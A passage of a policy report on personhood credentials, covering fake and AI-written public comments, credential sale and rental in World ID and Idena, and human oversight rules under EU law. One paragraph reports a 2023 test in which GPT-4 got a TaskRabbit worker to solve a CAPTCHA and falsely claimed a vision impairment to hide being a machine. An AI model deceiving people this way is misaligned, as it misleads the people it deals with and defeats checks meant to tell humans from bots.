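| Objection | Schemes it applies to |
|---|---|
| Some people can't enrol | Every scheme, though varied routes reduce the number |
| Holders can't replace stolen data | Biometric schemes |
| People have fewer pseudonyms | Any scheme that enforces one identity per person |
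| Someone can force a holder to reveal their accounts | Mainly schemes that derive lasting pseudonyms from one secret |
| An issuer can shut a person out | Every scheme with issuers, but most seriously those with only one |
| People without a credential look suspicious | Every widely used scheme, including PACT |
| Sites begin to demand other attributes | Every scheme whose credentials can carry them |

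Having several issuers reduces the power of each and gives people more pseudonyms, but it weakens the limit of one account per person. The choice of issuer also means little unless services accept all the issuers.

### Whether sites would otherwise demand identification

Supporters' main reply to all these objections is that refusing credentials won't preserve the open web. Cloudflare argues that sites already block shared connections and require accounts, and will do so more often if they can't control abuse in a way that protects privacy. It adds that a browser can show users what proof a site wants and help them refuse, whereas sites now collect many identifying details without users noticing. Sites also face legal pressure to identify users, since about half of US states already have some kind of online age verification law.

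But a convenient credential may bring checks to sites that would never have required a passport. Suppose Ana uses 100 sites, and 20 of them would require identification if no credential existed. With a credential, those 20 require only proof of personhood, which reveals less about her, but so do another 50 that would have required nothing. EFF expects a similar change with digital ID, from showing a card two or three times a week to proving one's age to several sites every day.

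Nobody has measured which effect would be larger. But demands for identification are not inevitable. The UK government dropped its digital ID scheme in July 2026 after almost three million people signed a petition against it. Voters cannot put the same pressure on thousands of websites that each make their own rules. For that reason, rud.is calls for PACT's partners to agree before launch that sites may speed up visitors with tokens but never penalise those without, and that anyone refused a token can appeal.

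## Whether automated submissions change what institutions decide

An institution without personhood checks will receive more automated submissions, and the harm depends partly on whether those submissions change its decisions. In 2021, after investigators found that millions of comments sent to a US regulator were fake, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that AI could produce convincing comments in bulk and drown out real citizens. Officials have limited time to read submissions and may mistake a paid campaign for public opinion.

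Others think decisions depend on the substance of comments, so extra copies make little difference. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that US law doesn't require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive. AI also helps more people take part. *SB 1159* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) notes that AI may be especially valuable to people with disabilities, who are among the 200 people the old complaint form kept out.

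The two sides often have different kinds of submissions in mind. A campaign that invents people, or signs real people's names without their consent, misleads officials about who holds an opinion. But a real person who has AI draft a letter may agree with everything in it.

### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, repealed rules that barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It had received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

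| Source of the fake comments | Number | Position on the rules | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign paid for by the broadband industry | More than 8.5 million | Repeal | Mostly real people's, without consent |
| A 19-year-old in California | More than 7.7 million | Keep | Invented |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | Keep | Unknown, many with foreign addresses |

The industry group Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on its comments, or about 50 cents each. The companies it hired to find supporters instead copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to join. One company used details from a data breach. Another used a text-generation program to write more than a million comments, according to ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake*. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies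 knew about the fraud. Three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million.

The fake comments on the FCC's proposal to repeal net neutrality rules may have made the repeal easier to defend. Internal documents described the aim of the campaign for repeal as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The comments probably didn't cause the repeal, because the FCC had already proposed it. The FCC also didn't decide by counting comments, since about 9.3 million of the fake ones favoured keeping the rules. Anyone who wanted to know what the public thought had to find about four million real comments among 22 million.

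### Machine-written letters that people couldn't recognise

Farrell and Schneier thought investigators had detected the 2017 fraud because it was relatively crude. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested whether comments written by a language model would be harder to detect. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions*, Weiss submitted 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health coverage for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments on the proposal. Weiss asked people to tell the machine-written comments from human ones, and they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss then withdrew the comments, so the study couldn't show whether they would have changed the decision.

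Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested how politicians respond to AI-written emails in *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023). In 2020 they sent 7,132 US state legislators 32,398 emails about six issues, including guns and schools. Students wrote some of the emails and the language model GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators answered about 17% of the students' emails and 15% of the model's.

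GPT-3 was much weaker than today's models, so the gap would probably be smaller now. The experiment shows that machine-written letters can take up a legislator's time, which supports the worry that they could drown out real voters. But it didn't measure whether legislators who answered the letters also changed their votes.

### The air-quality vote in Southern California

In June 2025 the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against rules to shift sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments. Matt Klink, a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, had hired a company called CiviClick to generate the emails. He didn't answer when reporters asked who had paid for the campaign.

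Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails and five replied. Two said they had sent a letter, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of letters sent without consent could be from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't a random sample, because someone angry about a forgery has more reason to reply than someone who sent a letter months ago and forgot.

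Staff also found that several messages that appeared to come from different people had been sent from a single CiviClick address. One email thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that the agency had written. Both findings are suspicious, though a platform that sends letters for real supporters might also use one address for many people.

In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, Klink said the aim was "real emails from real voters". CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so about 4% of them would have had to send a message. That rate is believable if sending a message takes a single click, but this doesn't show that those people sent them.

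It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times couldn't establish how the campaign had used AI, according to its report, which Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. CiviClick advertises its AI tools, but its chief executive later denied using them in this campaign. A coalition of local governments repeated the claims in stronger form, telling the Assembly committee that a consultant had used AI to generate the emails and that "many" of the people the agency checked with were unaware of them, although the agency had found three.

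Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink agrees, but consultants have an interest in saying their campaigns work. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted for them, so a modest influence could have changed the outcome.

But the board was under pressure from many sources. LAist reported that a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board adopted the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and many people at the board's meeting objected to the cost. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, members who asked for milder options cited costs and the electric grid. The evidence can't separate the emails' effect from the effect of everything else.

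Officials can expose a false letter by writing back. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, which were part of another campaign involving CiviClick, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. Checking a few letters this way takes little time, but an agency with 20,000 has to rely on a sample, and it may learn little if hardly anyone replies, as happened in Los Angeles.

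### Fewer letters in the Bay Area and Ohio

A similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area involved far fewer letters. Regulators there were considering when to enforce a rule that would phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent a comment, so some of the letters apparently used real names without consent.

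The regulator's staff noted the opposition and recommended a one-year delay. Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the quarter when it campaigned against the rule, though the Council didn't say what the money was for. The order of events fits the claim that the letters mattered, but the staff might have recommended a delay anyway.

Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) questioned at least 34 letters opposing the Crossroads Solar Grazing Center, a planned 94-megawatt solar farm in Ohio that would also graze sheep. Most of the letters appear to come from people who don't exist or don't live where they claim. Reporters searched voter records and a directory for all 34 names and could confirm only one in the stated town, according to Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?*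 They later found seven more suspect comments. A missing name doesn't prove that a person is invented, because such records are incomplete, but gaps in the records are unlikely to explain 33 unconfirmed names out of 34.

One person could write 41 short letters in a day or two, so the fraud didn't require AI, and nobody has established that AI was involved.

The state board refused the permit in 2026. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the suspicious comments but deferred to local governments that opposed the project. The project met all the other legal requirements, but the board concluded that it "fails to serve the public interest". The board's reasons suggest that it would have refused the permit even without the suspicious comments, unless they had also influenced the local governments.

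Ohio has done little to prevent a repeat, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). That matters because state law makes local opposition relevant to a board's decision, so the board can't dismiss letters just because they contain no new technical argument.

### Complaints from people who now have help

Each complaint to the CFPB, the US consumer finance bureau, is about one person's own problem, and the Bureau doesn't need to count opinions. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports a fivefold rise by September 2026. According to Chen, the researcher Chris Schmitz found that ordinary people caused the rise because AI had made filing easier. The Bureau partly blames credit repair firms.

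Chen doesn't give a starting date or the underlying figures for the fivefold rise. The Bureau's total only doubled between 2024 and 2025, to 6.6 million. A fivefold rise to that level would have to start from about 1.3 million a year, so Chen's starting point is probably earlier than 2024.

The totals don't show how many people used AI, but *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated from the wording of complaints that about 18% of their text was AI-assisted by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had a degree, which fits the idea that AI helps people who struggle with official writing. Because the estimate ends in 2024, it can't explain the doubling in 2025.

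The CFPB passes complaints to companies, which decide whether to offer a refund or another remedy. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin found that AI-assisted complaints were more likely to receive a remedy. They used statistical methods to separate the effect of AI from differences between people who chose to use it and people who didn't. An experiment also suggested that AI made complaints clearer and more persuasive.

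This is better evidence of a changed decision than any of the public comment cases, and many of the people who benefited probably had good claims. But if AI helped by making some complaints stand out, the advantage may shrink as more people use it. The rate of successful complaints also doesn't show whether companies are making worse decisions by paying out on well-written but baseless complaints.

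### A count that anyone could raise

A large comment count isn't evidence of AI use, and it may not even mean that many comments were submitted. On regulations.gov, where many US agencies collect comments, anyone who attached a file could enter how many people or organisations it represented. The site added that number, up to 999,999, to the total without checking it.

*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026) describes how Marcum and Haddad tested the loophole in July on a proposal about wilderness land. By the next day, the proposal's comment count had risen from 310 to more than a million. They had been investigating a White House budget office proposal on federal grants, which news outlets said had drawn 500,000 comments. By October, the site showed that the grants proposal had received 496,606 comments, but only 164,654 were posted.

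The gap between comments received and comments posted can have several causes, as these examples show.

| Proposal | Received | Posted | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilderness land | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The researchers' test |
| Federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably self-declared numbers |
| Safety order for one Airbus Canada aircraft | 656,575 | 4 | Unproven, but no other explanation found |
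| Federal protection of waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | Mostly mass campaigns, for which the agency posts one sample letter |

The critics' first correction, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), was also wrong. It predicted that the true number for the grants proposal would be close to the roughly 50,000 already posted, but the agency eventually posted three times as many. The government removed the question from the form on September 4 and gave the count a clearer label six days later, but it didn't correct the old totals.

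It was clear which side most commenters were on, despite the inflated count. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* describes an analysis of about 51,000 posted comments, 94% of which opposed the grants proposal. Only about 16% of the comments were form letters, but nearly nine in ten of the comments in favour were copies of a single form letter. Observers learned far more from reading a sample than from the total count, though they couldn't tell from it whether each author was real.

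### Substance, volume and the time to read

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to let the public comment on most proposed rules and to consider the relevant points it raises. Courts expect agencies to answer significant objections and can overturn a rule if the agency ignored one. A single letter that identifies a serious flaw can therefore matter more than a million that say only "I oppose this". It makes little legal difference whether AI helped write that letter.

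Agencies received large numbers of comments long before AI agents. Marcum and Paine found that published comments on regulations.gov averaged about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. A few proposals with organised campaigns drew most of the comments. Agencies have learned to treat thousands of identical letters as a single argument signed by many people.

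That method works less well if AI words every letter differently. Staff can read one form letter and count the copies, but checking 10,000 different letters for new points would take 833 hours at five minutes each. A campaign can therefore delay a rule, or cause staff to miss a good argument, even if the agency ignores the number of letters.

Some agencies now use AI to read comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies commenters as supporting, opposing or neutral toward a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments by topic and attitude. Former officials warn that courts could overturn rules if an agency can't explain how it reached its decision. A tool that records only support and opposition measures what the law treats as least important,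 and could miss a letter that the agency has to answer.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures, asked in October 2026 for information on how agencies process comments. In 2021 it had recommended that agencies distinguish mass comments, computer-generated comments and comments sent under someone else's name. Individual scandals don't show how much staff time agencies spend on such comments or whether their methods still find the useful ones. The new request could produce evidence on both questions.

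The legal emphasis on substance protects federal rules better than local decisions. The Los Angeles board's elected and appointed members may reasonably care how many residents object, so it matters a great deal to such a board whether 20,000 letters come from 20,000 people. If the board ignored numbers altogether, it would disregard people who have a strong view but no technical argument.

### What California's new laws forbid

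A California law signed in September 2026 makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a person contacted a government agency (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own letters if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

The law doesn't set a numerical limit. In Britain, a service called Objector uses AI to find grounds for opposing a planning application and write the objection. Someone in California who used a similar tool against one building next door would surely be within the law's limit, but someone who used it against 50 projects across a county might not be.

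The ban also applies only to people who use AI. It wouldn't cover copied names, such as most of those in the 2017 broadband campaign, or the CiviClick emails if the company's account of how it made them is true. Another California law, signed in July, covers some of these cases. It bars organisations that employ lobbyists from contacting state officials under a fake identity or in someone's name without permission, according to the California State Assembly (2026). It may not cover contact with regional bodies such as the two air-quality boards.

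Enforcement will be hard. SB 1159 lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee describes these as tools for images, audio and video, which don't help with a written letter. The civil liberties groups Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition objected that officials might mistake a human commenter for an AI and ignore them. Californians can comment at local meetings under an alias, and an agency that investigated every suspicious letter would threaten that right. A personhood credential could reduce this conflict, but not for people who can't get one.

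### Scientists who limit what they read

Scientists who screen papers face the same shortage of reading time, though they usually don't doubt that the authors are real. In October 2026 arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

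Submissions still rose by about 4% in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without the cap, and one month is too short to judge. But a cap of two papers per author wouldn't stop a large number of people from submitting one each, just as a limit on complaints per person wouldn't stop the 9,000 small claims.

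STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, will limit each author to five submissions in 2027, publish the authors' names and require a video in which an author explains the work. In *Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the conference's committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee still allows authors to use AI.

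The video meets Spence's condition for a useful signal better than a longer paper would, because explaining a proof is easier for someone who understands it. An author could read out an AI's script, but they would have to do it in public and under their own name. The rules didn't keep submissions down. STOC's public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. Watching ten minutes of video for each would take reviewers about 278 hours, before reading any papers. AI has also made it easier to solve hard problems, so many of the extra papers may be good, and the rise isn't a measure of abuse.

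Galdin and Silbert found that after AI made tailored proposals easy to write, employers on Freelancer.com gave them less weight and relied more on reputation. Officials may respond to fake comments in the same way. One reader of the July post about regulations.gov had audited bulk comments submitted between 2005 and 2020. The reader reported that established organisations hadn't inflated their numbers because they didn't want agencies to catch them lying, and suggested letting only registered organisations submit comments in bulk for their supporters. That would make the numbers more trustworthy and save staff time. But if officials trust only groups they already know, people who write on their own may lose influence, even if no fake letter ever changes a decision.

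## Whether personhood credentials stay with the people who hold them

A personhood credential could help officials trust a letter from a stranger, but only if the person who enrolled also sent the letter, which the credential can't show. When Ana joins a forum, her phone proves that it holds a secret number signed by the issuer. Anyone who has her unlocked phone, or a copy of the number, can produce the same proof. The issuer checked that she was a living person when she enrolled, but it may never check who holds the credential after that.

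The privacy that protects Ana also makes it harder to notice when someone else is using her credential. A bank may spot a stranger using an account because it knows the customer's name and habits, but a forum that knows Ana only as 7f3a has less information to compare against. The issuer can't see where the credential is used.

Ana might sell her credential or rent it out. A violent partner might force her to log in, or a thief might copy the secret without her knowledge. She might also give the credential to her own AI agent. What an issuer can do depends largely on whether Ana wants its help. If she learns that a thief has her credential, she will report it and come back for a new one. If somebody is coercing her, she may be too afraid to report it. If she is renting it out, she will pass any check the issuer sets, because she wants the arrangement to last.

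### Agents and thieves

Handing a credential to an agent does the least harm to a system that counts people. BGIN's *Proof of Personhood*, a working-group proposal to which World contributes, argues that an agent acting for a human isn't a Sybil attack. That is right for counting, since Ana still has one account. But if 10,000 people let one company's agents write their comments and never read them, an agency would correctly count 10,000 people even though the company had chosen most of the words.

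Theft can happen before the victim has a credential. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security* reports that criminals can buy a scan of someone's identity document and a matching selfie for about the price of a takeaway meal. If an issuer accepts these images, a thief can enrol first, and the issuer will then reject the real person as a duplicate.

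A service can also let thieves in by mistake, since a credential protects an account only if every way into the account requires it. *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* (Torpey, 2026) reports that nearly 500 users of the betting site Polymarket US lost control of their accounts in July 2026. Someone who tried to open a new account with an existing user's details, such as a stolen Social Security number, got into that user's account without a password.

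### Paying people to be present

People sold proof of human presence online long before anyone issued a personhood credential. In 2010 Marti Motoyama and colleagues studied services that passed CAPTCHAs to human workers, and found that a thousand solutions sold for about $1, while workers earned as little as half that. A human solved each test, as its makers intended, but that person was a paid worker rather than the site's visitor.

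In 2023 OpenAI described a test of its model GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. With the researchers' help, the model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. That was an experiment, but by 2026 agents could recruit people for offline tasks through RentAHuman, the service DiResta describes. Its existence doesn't show how often agents hire people to pass personhood checks.

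One worker can solve hundreds of CAPTCHAs in a day, but has only one credential from each issuer to sell.

### The trade in World IDs

In 2023 the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that sellers were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30, for use with Worldcoin (now World). Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* notes that BlockBeats didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had enrolled with them. The company denied having a problem with black-market scans but said it had found several hundred cases of fraud. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* describes buyers who allegedly persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their World IDs and digital coins for cash.

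Better evidence comes from Singapore, where police arrested five people in August 2024 and seized more than 200 mobile phones. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested For Suspected Involvement* (2024), police suspected three of the men of recruiting people to open Worldcoin accounts, then buying the accounts and coins from them for cash. The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024) reported that police were investigating seven people by September.

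Many of the buyers may have wanted the free coins more than the proof of personhood. Gizmodo reported in 2023 that they wanted coins that Worldcoin had yet to release. Ferreira and do Carmo (2025) report in *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* that people in Brazil could later get coins worth about 600 reais, or $105, for a scan. If a buyer pays $30 for an account and collects $105 in coins, the buyer comes out $75 ahead and still has the credential. An issuer that pays people to enrol may therefore be subsidising the people who buy their accounts.

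World has responded by making a bought ID less reliable. Version 2.0 let holders return to an Orb and reset their ID, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin adds face biometrics, major consumer platforms in digital ID upgrade*, so a seller could cancel an ID after selling it. In September 2024 the company began to test Face Auth, which compares a new selfie with the Orb picture stored on the holder's phone. Haig reports in *Worldcoin Pilots ‘Face Auth’ Account Verification To Prevent Fraud* that it was meant to curb both sales and thefts of IDs.

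World ID 4.0, released in April 2026, replaced a credential tied to one device with an account that works on several, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. That helps people who lose a phone, but it could also make an ID easier to share unless the account also requires a face check. World also promotes "human continuity", which SecurityBrief explains as tying online actions to a verified person and not just to a device. World hasn't shown how much these changes have reduced sales of IDs.

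### How 23 operators came to control Idena

The fullest account of what can happen after enrolment concerns Idena, the network whose members all take a short online test at the same time. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (*Compressed to 0*, 2024) traced its public transactions from August 2019 to May 2022. They found that software failed to create fake accounts in that period, and roughly estimated that even an unusually quick person could pass the test for only two or three accounts.

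Idena also had a defence against members selling their accounts. The system locked up a fifth of the digital coins each member earned until the member closed the account. Anyone who sold an account could keep a copy of its secret key, then use it to close the account and take the locked coins. Buyers had little reason to take that risk, and the study found that the defence discouraged trading.

Instead, operators paid recruits to take the test every one to three weeks, controlled the keys to their accounts and collected the coins. Some recruits used altered software that hid the key from them. The defence against sale relied on the original holder knowing the key, so it didn't protect these recruits.

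The arrangement was visible in the transactions because groups of accounts repeatedly sent their coins to one address at the same moment and got nothing back. In December 2020, a Russian operator admitted finding more than 500 people who would take the test for pay.

In March 2021 Idena began letting members join openly declared pools, partly to make these groups visible. This also made large pools cheaper to run, because a pool needed only one computer on the network, however many accounts it had. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts grew from 22% of the network to 61%, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

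Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts. In every pool, they found signs that somebody other than the members had the keys. Payments between pools showed that some shared an operator, so the 31 pools had 23 operators in total. In May 2022, these operators controlled at least 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. The three largest operators controlled 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

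An operator could hold members' keys without exploiting them. Some members may have been happy to let somebody else handle the technical work, and operators said they were providing a service. The researchers conclude that most recruits didn't understand what they had given up, since they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints or lawsuits from members over broken deals. This evidence is indirect, but two operators, in Russia and Indonesia, who together had about 14% of the accounts, confirmed that they paid people to take the test. An operator in Egypt shared pictures of children taking part, and it is unclear whether the children were paid or thought it was a game.

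One of the study's authors founded Idena, and two own its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate the 40% figure. It may be too low, because the researchers didn't analyse 84 medium-sized pools that held another 21.5% of the accounts.

The researchers blame the payments. A member typically earned between $2 and $14 per test, which took about half an hour. The researchers estimated median wages at $2.18 an hour in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. An operator who paid a Russian recruit the median wage spent $1.09 per test and kept between $0.91 and $12.91. Anyone who understood the system could therefore earn more by hiring people unfamiliar with it than by taking the test alone.

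World has discussed using its network to distribute a basic income funded by AI, and Ohlhaver and colleagues expect larger payments to attract more of these operators. An issuer that pays nothing would remove this motive, but a credential that gives access to votes, tickets or aid would still be worth renting out to somebody who values those things more than the holder does.

World argues in a white paper, quoted in Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents*, that proof of personhood keeps power away from people with "purchased accounts" by making participation "human-bounded". But participation in Idena was also human-bounded, and 23 operators controlled two-fifths of it.

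Idena limited the political power of pools by giving each one a single vote. In May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts had 61% of accounts but only 2.4% of votes. But the limit worked because operators had declared their pools to save on computers. If votes had been worth more to them than the savings, they would have had a reason to hide their pools.

### What it costs to rent a crowd

Even if people can rent out their credentials, requiring one makes it far more expensive to fake a large number of participants. If a usable credential rents for $30, close to the sale price BlockBeats reported, a campaign would have to pay $3 million for 100,000 false participants. When accounts are free, software can open them for almost nothing.

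The broadband industry's campaign in 2017 paid $4.2 million for more than 8.5 million fake comments. At $30 each, that money would have bought 140,000. If the four million or so real comments had still arrived, the fakes would have been about 3% of the total. The 19-year-old who sent more than 7.7 million comments on the other side would have needed over $231 million at the same price.

Three million dollars is far too much to spend on making a forum post look popular, but it is little in a contest worth billions. Close contests can also be cheap to rig. In the earlier example of a survey that split 510 to 490, 21 extra responses reversed the result, and at $30 each they would cost $630. Each false participant may also do more harm than an ordinary fake account, because the credential gives people a reason to believe it.

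Concert tickets fall in between. SecurityBrief reports that World's Concert Kit lets artists reserve seats for verified humans. A reseller who makes $50 on a seat could pay a verified person $30 and keep $20, but would need to pay 300 people to get 300 seats.

The true price could be well above or below $30. Idena's operators recruited people for rewards that sometimes came to only $2 a test, and somebody who rents a credential once might use it at several services. But a campaign that needed 100,000 credentials would have to find 100,000 people willing to rent theirs out, which would push up the price. Any of those people might also reveal the scheme, and the Singapore police began their investigation after receiving reports.

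Supporters of credentials can reply that they promised only to make false accounts more expensive. Adler and colleagues list theft and illicit purchase among the threats, and argue that credentials greatly reduce the scale of deception without ending it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* says only that issuers should provide ways to "mitigate the impact of transfer or theft". This is a good answer for forums and free trials, where a few false accounts do little harm, but a poor one for a binding vote, where the organisers have to know that there are fewer false votes than the winning margin.

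### Checks after enrolment

Issuers and services can do more to keep a credential with its holder. The entries in this table are judgements.

| Remedy | What it stops best | What it misses | Cost to honest holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face or iris check at each use | Theft and outright sale | Rental and coercion | A camera check every time, and more handling of biometric data |
| Short expiry | Long use of a stolen or bought credential | Holders who renew for a renter | Repeated enrolment |
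| Revocation | Theft, and sales where the buyer fears cancellation | Holders who don't want to cancel | The issuer may have to store more about them |
| Limits per credential | Heavy use of any one credential | Campaigns that can pay many people | Fewer accounts and pseudonyms |
| Penalties for sale | Large, visible trading operations | Operators abroad and private deals | Risk of punishment for people who were tricked |

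A face check at each use stops a thief who has only the phone, and it makes a sale nearly worthless, since the buyer would need the seller's face every time. A renter can still pay the holder to look into the camera, but the check raises the price. If a forum required a check every week and each holder charged $2 per check, 100,000 false accounts would cost $10.4 million a year, compared with a single payment of $3 million.

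The check is also only as reliable as the phone. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, World admitted in its documentation that nobody can be certain a user's device is running the right code or that its camera image is real. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World's new products for banks include "liveness" checks, which are meant to establish that a living person is in front of the camera. An iris check at an Orb would be harder to fool, but hardly anyone would travel to one every time they logged in. Zoom's badge is a compromise, since a single face check lasts between a day and a month.

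Adler and colleagues think short expiry may be easier for some issuers than repeated checks, which are hard to carry out privately. A credential that sells for $30 and lasts a year costs its buyer $2.50 a month. If it lasts a month, the buyer has to pay $30 every month or find a cheaper seller. But if each renewal takes half an hour, an honest holder would spend six hours a year on renewals instead of half an hour. Idena had members prove their personhood every few weeks, which made buying accounts unattractive but gave operators a reason to keep recruits available.

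An issuer can revoke a credential only if it can tell which one to cancel, and this may reduce holders' privacy. Adler and colleagues point out that easy replacement discourages theft, because a thief can't expect to keep the credential for long, but if replacement is too easy, one person could collect several. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Orb's Eye* warns that biometric enrolment ties a person to the system permanently, which limits cancellation.

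Revocation can also help someone under coercion. If Ana can visit the issuer alone and replace her credential, she can take it back from a partner who controls her phone. A face check at each use might make her situation worse, because her partner would need her present every time. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* treats protection against coercion and theft as part of what personhood should guarantee, so an issuer can't judge a remedy only by how many false accounts it prevents.

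Cryptographers have also tried to make holders unwilling to share. In a 2001 design by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya, anyone who shares one credential has to share all of them. This would deter Ana from renting out her forum account if the renter also got access to her bank account. It would be a much weaker deterrent for a poor recruit with no bank account, and it would make theft more damaging for everyone.

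Limits on each credential work no matter how someone came to control it. The relationship credentials that Choudhuri and colleagues propose could make a rented credential even less useful, because a stranger paid to take the test would have no record of real dealings with the community, though newcomers would lack one too.

In 2026 Singapore's police were investigating 30 people over suspected illegal gambling and misuse of bank accounts, including whether some had given others access to Singpass, the national digital identity, according to Sumsub's *Singapore Police Investigate 30 Suspects Over Illegal Online Gambling* (2026). If they had, even a state-backed identity in the holder's own name doesn't always stay with its holder. The suspected offence was providing payment services without a licence, which carries up to three years in prison. The police also warned holders that they would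 be liable if somebody misused an account they had sold. Penalties have to reach the right people, because such a warning may deter sellers but could also stop people who were tricked from coming forward.

Prosecuting operators would make more sense than prosecuting the people they recruit, since Idena had only 23 large operators for thousands of accounts. But the operators the researchers could locate were in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, where the researchers thought recruits would struggle to get help from the courts.

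## Whether a human in the loop is paying attention

Rules that require a human in the loop to approve an AI system's recommendations are attention requirements too, because the approval is meant to show that somebody examined the recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this role from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop", who sets its objectives and reviews its overall performance. A human in the loop has to act on every case, so this role takes the most time and gives a person the most chances to approve something without reading it.

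### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The supplier must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from that check.

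These duties do not apply yet because amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October. The duties were delayed partly because the standards bodies missed their deadlines for explaining how to comply.

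Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers must be able to do. It doesn't require a record that anyone read a particular case, so a well-designed system could still have overseers who approve everything.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. European data protection authorities therefore said in 2018 that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK regulator has said that rubber-stamping isn't enough.

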